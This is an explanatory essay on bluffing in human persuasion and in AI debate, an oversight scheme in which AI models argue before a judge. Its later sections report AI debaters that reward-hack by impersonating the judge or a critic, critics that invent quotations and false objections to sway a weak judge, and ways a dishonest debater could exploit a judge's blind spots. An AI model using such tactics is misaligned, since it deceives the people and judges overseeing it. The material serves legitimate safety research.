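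A claim is a bluff if the speaker lacks support for it, even if it turns out to be true. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) separates support from truth in a pair of experiments. For example, a witness with good evidence might confidently identify the wrong passenger in a car because the passenger has an identical twin. Another might identify the right passenger by luck, with security footage showing that he could never have seen the man's face. In the experiments, strong evidence restored trust in confident speakers who turned out to be wrong, and weak evidence damaged trust in those who turned out to be right.

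So people will punish a bluff even when its conclusion is true, if they learn what the evidence was. They rarely learn this, because few people check the reasoning behind a correct prediction.

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that a confident speaker in effect accepts a penalty if she turns out to be wrong, which gives listeners a reason to believe her. In their experiments, people penalised an error more when they had believed the speaker because of her confidence than when they had believed her for another reason, such as a good record.

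If the penalty depends on commitment, a speaker can reduce it by committing to less. *Saying, presupposing and implicating* (Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues, 2018) found that speakers lost less trust over a false message when they had only implied it than when they had stated it or taken it for granted. Van Laar's arguers only imply that their arguments would survive a challenge. The councillor never says, "I can defend the step from their sales to ours," so an audience may not hold it against her when she can't.

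Weighing someone's confidence against her record also takes some maturity. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated informants. Children aged five and six used confidence and accuracy separately, but did not discredit informants for bad calibration.

### The people who got away with it

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found no penalty for overconfidence in three studies that either measured it in real groups or manipulated it. Overconfident people had higher status at first. After the other participants saw clear, objective information about how well each person had done, they still gave the overconfident people no lower status than people who had judged themselves accurately.

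Anderson and Moore later joined Tenney to find out why the two lines of research conflicted. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, noticed that the witnesses had put their confidence into words, while the people in Kennedy's groups had mostly shown it in their voice and posture. An explicit claim is easier to remember, repeat and compare with the facts than a firm voice, and people who only sound confident can deny that they claimed anything.

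In the first experiment, 444 people online practised guessing emotions from photographs of faces and then chose one of two candidates as a partner for a round with a prize draw. Their chances of winning depended on the average of their own score and the partner's. Half of them read what each candidate thought of his own practice score. One was sure he had done better than "the vast majority", and the other thought he was probably below average. The other half instead watched videos in which the candidates talked about things like where they were from, one leaning back with his arms spread and the other hunched and mumbling. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again.

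The table shows how many chose the confident candidate before and after learning the scores, in this experiment and three variations on it.

| Participants | In words: before | In words: after | By manner: before | By manner: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 444 online | 68% | 40% | 69% | 67% |
| 201 online, guessing ages | 59% | 36% | 69% | 66% |
| 311 online, female candidates | 69% | 38% | 71% | 66% |
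| 256 students, who met the candidates in the manner condition | 60% | 37% | 66% | 65% |

Confident words backfired every time, while a confident manner remained an advantage. The difference was large, but it came more from changes in the rivals' ratings than from changes in the confident candidates' own. In the first experiment, people rated how much they wanted each man as a partner on a six-point scale. The man who had boasted in words fell from 4.39 to 2.80, and the man with the confident manner fell almost as far, from 4.12 to 2.82. The rival who had admitted to doubts stayed at 3.19, while the one who had only looked timid dropped from 3.07 to 2.45. The pattern was even stronger in the experiment with female candidates.

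The confident candidates were penalised for the bad score in both conditions, and much of the reversal came from people crediting candidates who had warned them. A debater facing a bluffer may therefore gain nothing when the bluff is exposed if she has only looked unsure. She does better if she has said exactly how far her own evidence goes.

A critic could also object that the man leaning back in his chair never overclaimed. He was talking about his home town, and people may have thought he was confident in general but bad at reading faces. Tenney and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one experiment, 536 people watched identical videos of candidates tapping at a tablet, one nodding and fluid, the other slow and hesitant. Among those who believed the candidates were doing the emotion test, 83% chose the confident man before they knew the scores and 47% afterwards. Among those who believed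 the candidates were rating products, the figures were 77% and 63%. So a confident manner does stop protecting people when it is clearly about the task they did badly.

In the other test, students watched two advisers recommend business decisions. Some saw the videos without sound, so they could judge only by general demeanour. They still rated the confident adviser as surer of his decisions than the cautious one, at 4.91 against 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 6. People therefore infer from a speaker's manner how sure he is of what he is saying, but they don't hold him accountable for the confidence he conveys that way.

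In a further experiment, both candidates denied, after their bad scores came out, that they had ever been confident. Participants rated how believable the denial was on a six-point scale. The average was 3.63 for the man who had only acted confident and 2.33 for the man who had said he was confident, a difference of about one standard deviation. Participants found the first man's denial somewhat believable even though they had all seen the video.

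The explanation fits Kennedy's results reasonably well, but it doesn't show how a debater would fare. In all these experiments, the bad news came from the researchers, and nobody had any reason to doubt it. The participants also had money or a decision at stake, and no prior loyalty to either candidate.

### Politicians who get caught

Loyalty changes the result considerably. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan, Porter and colleagues ran two experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign. They showed people false or misleading statements by Donald Trump, one about crime from his convention speech and one about unemployment from a debate, and gave some participants a journalist's correction. The corrections made people's beliefs about crime and unemployment more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on what anyone thought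 of Trump.

Trump had made definite statements, so a deniable manner can't explain this. The kind of choice people faced probably explains more. Someone who picks a partner for an emotion test cares about one skill and has just learned that the person lacks it. A voter chooses a candidate for many reasons, and one wrong figure about crime may count for little among them. Paglieri and Castelfranchi's distinction applies here, because a challenger can win the exchange without getting what he wanted from it.

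Politicians may worry about fact-checkers all the same. Before the November 2012 elections, Nyhan and Reifler ran a field experiment on state legislators in nine American states (*The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites*, 2015). They sent a random subset a series of letters about the risks to their reputation and re-election if they were caught making questionable statements. Those legislators were substantially less likely than the others to get a bad rating from fact-checkers or to have their accuracy questioned in public.

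The letters did not make fact-checkers more active, so the legislators must have been responding to an existing risk that they had not been thinking about. It is harder to say how much more truthful they became, because the outcome counts only statements that somebody publicly disputed, and few legislators in any group had a statement disputed. A legislator could also avoid being disputed by saying less or being vaguer.

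The two studies are compatible. Nearly everyone already had an opinion of Trump in 2016, but many voters know almost nothing about their state legislator, so a story about a false statement could be most of what they ever hear about the legislator. Legislators may also overestimate how much voters care, in which case the deterrent works only as long as they keep believing it.

### The odds for a bluffer

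The partner experiments allow a rough estimate of when a boast helps a candidate more than it hurts. Suppose that two equally modest candidates would each be chosen half the time. In the first experiment, a candidate who boasted in words was chosen 68% of the time when nobody knew the scores, a gain of 18 points, and 40% of the time once the scores were known, a loss of 10. The boast therefore breaks even if the chance of exposure is 18/28, or about 64%. The break-even chances for the other three experiments in the table are 39%, 61% and 43%, in order.

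These figures can stand in very loosely for *s*, the gain from an unchallenged bluff, and *L*, the loss from an exposed one, in the payoff model. The model's illustrative numbers set the loss at twice the gain, so a bluffer broke even when one bluff in three was exposed. In these experiments the loss was about 0.6 to 1.6 times the gain, so the illustrative numbers, if anything, overstated the loss relative to the gain.

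Exposing a bluff in a debate takes several steps, any of which can fail. Suppose the opponent recognises the weak step in the argument half the time, challenges it in two thirds of those cases, and convinces the audience in four fifths of the challenges. The bluffer is then exposed 27% of the time, which is below the break-even point in all four experiments. These rates are invented, but they are not pessimistic, given how many of Rogers and Norton's viewers lost track of a question within minutes.

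The estimate covers a single choice between strangers. A speaker who faces the same audience every week has more to lose, because the witness experiments show that people apply what they learn about someone's confidence on one subject to other subjects. A bluffer's riskiest claim is a specific one in plain words that anyone can quote back at her, like Wilders's 100 billion. If she instead leaves the doubtful step unspoken and implies by her tone of voice that it is sound, she keeps most of the benefit, and her audience will have little to hold against her if it fails.

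## How AI debate protocols are meant to expose a false step

Human audiences rarely penalize a speaker for a doubtful step that she leaves unstated. Designers of AI debate try to expose such steps by requiring the arguer to state any step the challenger asks about. The exchange continues until the two sides' disagreement is small enough for a weak judge to check.

### Why lying should be the harder job

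AI debate favours honesty only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues assumed. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) therefore propose rating a debate design by how accurate the most persuasive answer is.

In one example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters disagree about where a traveller should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might change sides after each remark, so the debate should continue until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. A debater who drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii loses, even if Hawaii is the best choice.

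Under Irving's rules, a debate stays short by following one line of argument, and a debater loses if the opponent refutes a single point. Extra weak claims therefore only give the opponent more to attack, whereas in competitive debating a team can gain by making more claims than the other side has time to answer.

This seems hard on an honest debater whose case rests on several pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. Debaters could then use weak evidence as long as they didn't bluff about its strength.

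In the 2018 proposal, judges also automatically vote against any debater they catch lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that if lies are easier to refute, the best debaters should never lie under this rule. The paper relaxes the rule for its own debates.

Irving and colleagues also describe a game in which two players, but not the judge, see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each player may reveal one pixel. A player can claim that a certain pixel is green without revealing it. If the claim is false, the opponent will know and can win by revealing the pixel, which is conclusive evidence. An opponent's silence therefore amounts to agreement in this game. When the researchers played informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie.

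In another test, a judge program identified 59.4% of handwritten digits from six random pixels of each. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one of them arguing for a wrong digit, accuracy rose to 88.9%. It rose only to 74.4% when the lying debater did not have to name its digit in advance, because a debater is easier to catch once it has committed to a specific claim.

The premise can fail even with a good judge. A debater much stronger than its opponent may tell lies that the opponent can't refute. A losing debater has a reason to bluff, because only winning counts and it would probably lose anyway. Irving and colleagues suggest that graded scores might discourage such bluffs. They also worry that two honest debaters could forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and that lying would then become a winning strategy again.

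### Halving the disagreement

Some claims are too large to check directly. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers in a huge range. The arguer gives a total and then a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and the challenger picks a wrong one. The arguer then splits that half in the same way, and so on.

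Suppose the arguer says that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are really six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

| Range in dispute | Arguer's counts for the two halves | True counts | Challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to confirm that each pair of counts adds up and then check whether 15 is prime. The arguer has to put the extra prime somewhere in the range, and the challenger can find it wherever it is. A range of a million numbers takes 20 rounds and a range of a billion takes 30.

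In theory, this kind of debate can settle any question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes, while the judge does only quick calculations. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The challenger does need a lot of it, because to say which half is wrong, it has to know the right count for ranges far too large to check number by number.

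*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate could similarly narrow a dispute about computer code. One AI writes a large program, and another objects that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it. The objector disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The objector replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version without understanding the program.

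Halving can fail when the steps involve chance. In a weather simulation, for example, an arguer could choose a favourable outcome at every step. Each outcome would be plausible, but the combined result would be very improbable, and the challenger could not point to a single false step. Human judgement also involves chance, since people asked the same question give different answers.

### Calling one step

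*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) solves the problem of chance and drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocols, an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of work even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than either debater.

In the simplest protocol, the arguer writes out all its reasoning, the challenger names one step, and the judge checks whether that step follows from the earlier ones it relies on. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must fail, and an honest challenger can find it by working through the reasoning.

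The protocol for uncertain human judgement treats the reasoning as a long series of yes-or-no questions:

1. The arguer reports the probability that a person would answer yes to the next question.
2. Each debater supplies a random number to a fresh copy of the other. The two numbers together determine, with the reported probability, whether the reasoning continues from a yes or a no. Neither debater can choose a lucky outcome.
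3. The challenger either accepts the reported probability or stops the debate.
4. If the challenger stops the debate, the judge collects many human answers to that one question. The arguer loses if the share of yes answers is too far from the reported probability, and otherwise the challenger loses.
5. If the challenger never stops the debate, the answer to the last question decides who wins.

For example, suppose the arguer reviews the published studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It excludes one study and reports a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. If the challenger stops the debate there, the judge asks people only about that study. The arguer wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw.

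This is a formal version of calling a bluff. The arguer can admit doubt without penalty, because it loses only if it misstates how much doubt there is. A challenge stops the debate and decides it on that one objection, so a challenger that hasn't found a real error can expect to lose. Unlike the opponent in the payoff model, an honest challenger can work out whether the step is wrong before deciding whether to challenge it.

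### Twenty million answers

How close the reported probability has to be depends on a number *K*, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to human judgement. If *K* is 1, shifting the probability of a yes by up to 1 percentage point on every question changes the probability of the final answer by less than 1 point. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors set *d* to 150*K*, rounded up. The judge collects

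192 *d*² ln 100

answers, and the arguer loses if its probability is off by 1/(4*d*) or more.

| *K* | Error that loses the debate | Answers the judge collects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 percentage points | 20 million |
| 3 | 0.06 percentage points | 179 million |
| 10 | 0.02 percentage points | 2 billion |

The test has to be strict because an arguer could shift every probability slightly in its own favour, and over a long argument these small bluffs could add up and change the conclusion.

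If the arguer's claim is true, an honest arguer wins at least 60% of debates, however well the challenger plays. If the claim is false, an honest challenger keeps the arguer from winning more than 40%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict is more reliable, but it takes about 130 debates for that verdict to be right 99% of the time.

The theorem's main point is that the number of answers does not grow with the length of the argument, so a thousand-page contract needs no more checking than a ten-page one if *K* is the same. But during training the answers come from human raters, and nobody can pay for 20 million of them to settle one challenge. Some of that number comes from a loose bound in the proof, since a standard sampling formula gives about 2 million for the same precision. The researchers also checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean, using somewhat different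 constants.

An affordable version would have to tolerate more bluffing. If the judge asked only 100 people, chance alone could move the result by about 9 percentage points either way. The judge would have to allow for that, so an arguer that overstated a probability by 5 points would usually survive a challenge, though large bluffs would still be risky.

With *K* at 1, an honest arguer also has to predict how people would answer each question to within about 0.08 percentage points. The theorem applies only where the arguer can write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. For a large program, that would mean explaining how and why every part of the code works.

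After training, the debate still takes place, but no human checks any of it. The user trusts the arguer's answer unless the challenger objects. The system therefore treats silence as agreement, as Mackenzie's artificial conversations do, and this is safe only if training has produced a challenger that objects when it should.

### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. They model the problem as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two yes-or-no inputs into one output. The arguer writes down the value of every gate. If the final answer is wrong, at least one gate must have a value that does not follow from its inputs, and the challenger points to such a gate.

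With 1,024 gates, the challenger needs 10 bits to say which one it means. The judge reads those 10 bits, the value of the gate and its two inputs, or 13 bits in all. In general, a circuit with *s* gates requires at most

log₂ *s* + 3

bits. A trillion gates require 43.

The paper puts the number of bits the judge must read at around 20 for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. More precisely, 20 is the minimum if the answer depends on every bit of the input, and the maximum depends on the size of the circuit, but the judge reads very little in either case.

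These figures count bits, and a person can take anywhere from a second to a week to judge one bit. They also assume that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Whether real language models can debate this efficiently is an open question. All of these protocols require the honest challenger to be able to find the false step.

### An error nobody can find

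In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem they found after fixing several others in Irving's protocol, which they had been testing with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, according to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of their post. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution to it.

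Suppose an argument has 100 steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which. If exactly one is wrong and the challenger picks a step at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the error. The other 99% of the time, the judge checks a sound step and the arguer wins. With the illustrative payoffs used earlier, the challenger loses almost 3 points on average if it challenges and 1 if it stays silent, so it does better to say nothing about an argument it knows is wrong.

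The judge also learns very little from a failed challenge, even though the challenger loses under the rules. If the judge thought beforehand that the argument had a 50% chance of containing an error, finding one randomly chosen step to be sound should lower that only to 49.7%.

A challenger should not win just by saying that there is an error somewhere, because they could say this about any long argument, including a sound one. The judge would have no way to tell a justified suspicion from a bluff.

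The product of two very large primes is a real example. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find its two factors. An arguer can claim that the number is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. The challenger can run the test and know that the claim is false, but to win it has to say which range contains a factor, which it can't do.

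The bluff in this example is unusual because the arguer knows that the argument as a whole fails but can't identify a step that it couldn't defend. Asking for its confidence in each step doesn't help, because it could honestly report 99% for every one in the 100-step argument.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) names obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate and studies protocols in which the judge interacts with a single AI and no opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the opponent but change its task.

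### Making the arguer find the mistake

In prover-estimator debate, the challenger doesn't have to locate an error. It gives probabilities, and the arguer has to show that one of them is wrong. The arguer is called the prover and the challenger the estimator. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
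2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question down into a few smaller claims that would settle it.
3. The estimator says how likely the smaller claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each smaller claim true or false and so produces an answer to the larger question. The prover gains if this answer differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
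5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the two repeat the process with it.
6. When a claim is simple enough, a human judges it. The prover gains or loses according to whether the estimator's last probability was wrong in the predicted direction.

The possible rewards grow each round, so an honest prover that exposes the estimator late in the debate makes up for anything it lost earlier.

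In the argument with 100 steps, the estimator assumes that one step is false and that it could be any of them, so it gives each step a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. These probabilities are consistent. If the prover picks a step and predicts that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the remaining case. On average it gains nothing, because it can't find the error either.

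An estimator that dismisses every argument this way loses to a prover with a good, robust case. If the estimator gives a low probability to a claim that the prover can defend, the prover picks that claim, and the estimator is penalized for the size of its error when a human confirms the claim.

### Arguments that depend on every step

Now suppose that all 100 steps are true and the prover can defend each of them, but the estimator gives the same probabilities as before. The estimator has rejected a true conclusion outright, yet its probability for each step is only 1 percentage point too low, so the prover gains just 0.01 whichever step it picks.

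To limit this problem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if its conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. A smaller *ρ* means a more robust argument. The chain of 100 steps has a *ρ* of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly false.

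A conclusion that rests on many independent pieces of evidence is more stable. In one example, two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so *ρ* is 4. To reject the conclusion, an estimator has to give the favourable studies, on average, at least a 25% chance of being wrong. The prover can then pick a favourable study it can defend and gain 0.25.

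If an honest prover has a stable argument and can answer every smaller claim, the theorem guarantees it an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the prover breaks the question down. With one breakdown, the guarantee is one sixteenth for the drug and one ten-thousandth for the chain. Training would take an enormous number of debates for a reward that small to have any effect.

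Stability matters only for an honest prover. If the prover is dishonest, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep the prover's average reward down, even when the argument is unstable and nobody can locate the error. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting true conclusions. That is the safer mistake, but it means a correct mathematical proof, in which every step is essential, could lose to an estimator that expressed slight doubt about each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean and keeping this protocol for less exact claims.

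### What the theorem leaves open

In the July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that an earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which introduced an error into the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors.

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists for any given prover, but not that training will find it. The procedure in the proof improves the estimator by comparing its probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. The upper bound on the estimator's size also grows quickly with the number of smaller claims in each round, containing a factor of about 33,000 for five claims and about a billion for ten. A prover would therefore have to break the 100 steps into small groups over several rounds.

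The guarantee is also an average over many questions. It gives the prover an incentive to answer correctly, but the judge can't be sure who is right in any one debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) allows for this sort of limitation and lists four things a developer would need to show: the AI has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and its users can tolerate some errors. Theorems like this one help only with the second.

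We don't know how many real arguments are stable. Scientific and legal conclusions often draw on several kinds of evidence, but a single disputed assumption can also decide them. For example, the treatment of public goods decided the estimates of what immigration costs the Dutch treasury.

### A judge with a blind spot

All of these protocols end with a check that the judge is supposed to get right. Random mistakes do limited harm, because repeating the check will usually correct them. A dishonest debater can gain much more from a systematic mistake, which the judge makes every time.

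Suppose a judge can tell whether any number up to 128 is prime, except that he thinks 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. The arguer claims that this range contains 32 primes, when it contains 31. Each round splits the range in half, and an honest challenger disputes the half with the false count. After seven rounds, these correct objections have narrowed the dispute to 91. The judge wrongly confirms that 91 is prime, and the arguer wins.

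The judge in this example is right about 127 numbers out of 128, but the arguer needs only the one that the judge gets wrong. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often a dishonest debater can win. If the rules allowed another round, the challenger could point out that 7 × 13 is 91, and the judge could check the multiplication. This works for other mistakes only if people give them up when someone explains the error. Irving and colleagues worried that people might not be open to correction if the arguer began with a falsehood those people already believed.

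Asking more people the same question doesn't help when most of them are wrong. In the doubly-efficient protocol, the arguer wins by predicting what people will say. If three quarters of people wrongly see a flaw in the caffeine study, an arguer that reports 75% passes the test whether the judge asks a hundred people or 20 million. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras say it is an open problem whether debate can work when human judgement is wrong about some questions.

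Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call the exploitation of a judge's systematic errors "judge hacking". Their paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, shows that these errors could let dishonest debaters win and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. A larger jury doesn't help if its members share a bias.

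A calculation shows why diversity matters so much. Suppose each judge is always wrong about 1% of all possible claims, and the jury decides by majority. The table shows how many claims would fool the jury.

| Judges | No errors in common beyond chance | Half of each judge's errors shared by all | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 197 | 1 in 100 |
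| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |

With nine judges whose errors are unrelated, a dishonest debater would have to search through tens of millions of claims to find one that fools them. If the judges share half of their errors, going from three judges to nine makes almost no difference. Some claims would fool even the best jury in the table, so its safety depends on how many claims a debater can steer the debate towards and whether the debater can tell which of them will fool the jury.

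Real judges may make many of the same errors, especially if they are AI models. In *SLMJury* (2026), the strongest AI judges shared most of their mistakes, and the best jury of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Voudouris and colleagues also leave open how much weight a jury should give to its members' confidence, whether members should discuss the case before voting, and whether juries should include both people and AI models.

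Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even if a jury always reaches the right verdict, this doesn't determine which true claims a debater chooses along the way.

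## What AI debaters learn when they are trained to win

The theorems in the last section describe what debaters can achieve with the best possible strategies. Training only makes a model write more of whatever the judge scored highly, so if bluffs score highly, the model will bluff more.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters to win can make the judge more accurate. A small model, Llama 3 8B, was trained to debate questions about short stories, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. Consultants, which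 were trained without an opponent, came to quote less and repeat themselves more, and their training did not make the judge more accurate.

The debaters had learned to present evidence but showed little sign of having learned to expose each other's bluffs. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. The judge was just as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-round debates. Because the researchers assigned the answers, a debater could not learn to win by choosing the right one.

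### With and without a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the debater choose its answer. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The same model writes a solution as the proposer, then reads and responds to it as the critic. It can reason privately before each turn.

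The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays the same throughout training. It can solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The proposer starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. For each solution, the judge votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is right. The proposer's reward is the share of votes it wins, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

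A proposer trained with no critic soon learned to win votes without solving the problems, which is called reward hacking. It inserted comments into its solutions in which it pretended to be the judge, or a critic who had found nothing wrong. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

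One of its solutions was to a problem in which a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, while the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive straight after lunch and answered 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 in the morning, or may receive it later in the afternoon, and counting those cases gives 704. The judge accepted the solution, which included the claim that "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, was not taking part.

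With a critic, the proposer reached a slightly higher peak accuracy on problems it had not trained on:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. More importantly, the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, whereas without one it fell even as the proposer's reward kept rising. This is valuable because developers would use an AI judge mainly on questions whose answers they don't know, so they couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and they should stop training.

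The judge's performance explains much of the difference. Kenton and colleagues measured it as the correlation between verdicts and true answers, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The correlation declined steadily when the proposer trained alone and held up for much longer when there was a critic.

The difference in peak accuracy is less certain than it looks. The experiment had three training runs without a critic, four with one, and only one on true answers. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure overstates the certainty because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

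### Why the critic stopped conceding

The critic's standard instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" with a primary duty to the truth and required it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did late in training, even though roughly three quarters of the solutions were correct by then.

The researchers also tried instructions that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution and told the critic never to suggest that it was correct. With either set of instructions, critics ended up pointing out steps that the proposer really had skipped or quibbling about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex.

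The rewards explain why. If the solution is right, the critic concedes and all eight votes go to the proposer, the critic gets nothing. If the critic instead makes a false objection, it still gets nothing when no votes change, and it gets 0.125 when one vote in eight does. A false objection therefore does at least as well as an honest concession unless it makes the judge more favourable to the proposer.

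In the payoff model, a failed challenge had a lower payoff than silence, so challengers let some claims pass. Kenton's critic receives no extra penalty for a failed challenge, so it challenges almost everything. This protects the judge from a bluffing proposer, but the judge learns very little from the fact that the critic objected.

A spurious critique is an objection that the critic presents as decisive without having found a real flaw. Van Laar's scornful challenger does something similar. But in his account, and in most of the formal models in earlier sections, the bluffer is usually the arguer, and the danger is that nobody will object. In these experiments the opponent always objects, and much of the bluffing is in its objections.

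In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. After training, developers would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic, so they care whether the critic's pressure produces correct and well-behaved proposers.

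This is a reasonable defence if the judge can usually tell when the critic is misleading it. Even when it can't, accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that the first error teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas the second only withholds a reward. But the proposer and critic in Kenton's experiments are the same model, so rewarding it for misleading the judge in one role might make it more deceptive elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

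To test whether rewards could override instructions to deceive, they told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first it obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that the judge could see it was trying to be wrong. Later it ignored the instruction, solved the problems normally and reached a similar peak accuracy. However, a critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them.

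### Bluffing a weaker judge

The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. It could then rarely solve a problem itself and had to rely more on what the debaters told it.

Against this judge, the critic relied mostly on what Kenton and colleagues call "audacious bluffs". It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and it used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Its valid objections were almost always about something the proposer had copied incorrectly. The judge had the solution and could have checked the quotations against it, but the critic swayed it easily.

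The ordinary judge was harder to fool. In one problem, three expressions involving logarithms had to form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. The proposer found both solutions, 64 and ¼, checked them, and ruled out the special case in which the first term is zero. The critic claimed that the treatment of this case was contradictory and that the proposer had therefore missed solutions. The judge reworked the algebra and rejected the objection.

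With the weakened judge, the researchers also tried letting the proposer reply to the critic. The judge's verdicts and the proposer's answers were both most accurate with a critique and a rebuttal, less accurate with a critique alone, and least accurate with neither. Adding the rebuttal made the proposer almost as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. A rebuttal did not help when the judge was already strong enough to cope with the critic.

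The rebuttal improved the judge, which now seemed to concentrate on the details of the mathematics, possibly because two contradictory accounts of the same step gave it something specific to check. The debaters did not become more honest. The critic bluffed much as before, and the proposer replied in capital letters and made accusations of its own.

In one of these debates, the proposer had correctly solved a pair of equations. The critic could not name an error, but it asked the judge to "carefully examine" the proposer's use of a derivative, which it called crucial. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge agreed. The derivative was not crucial, though, because a few lines of algebra gave the answer without it.

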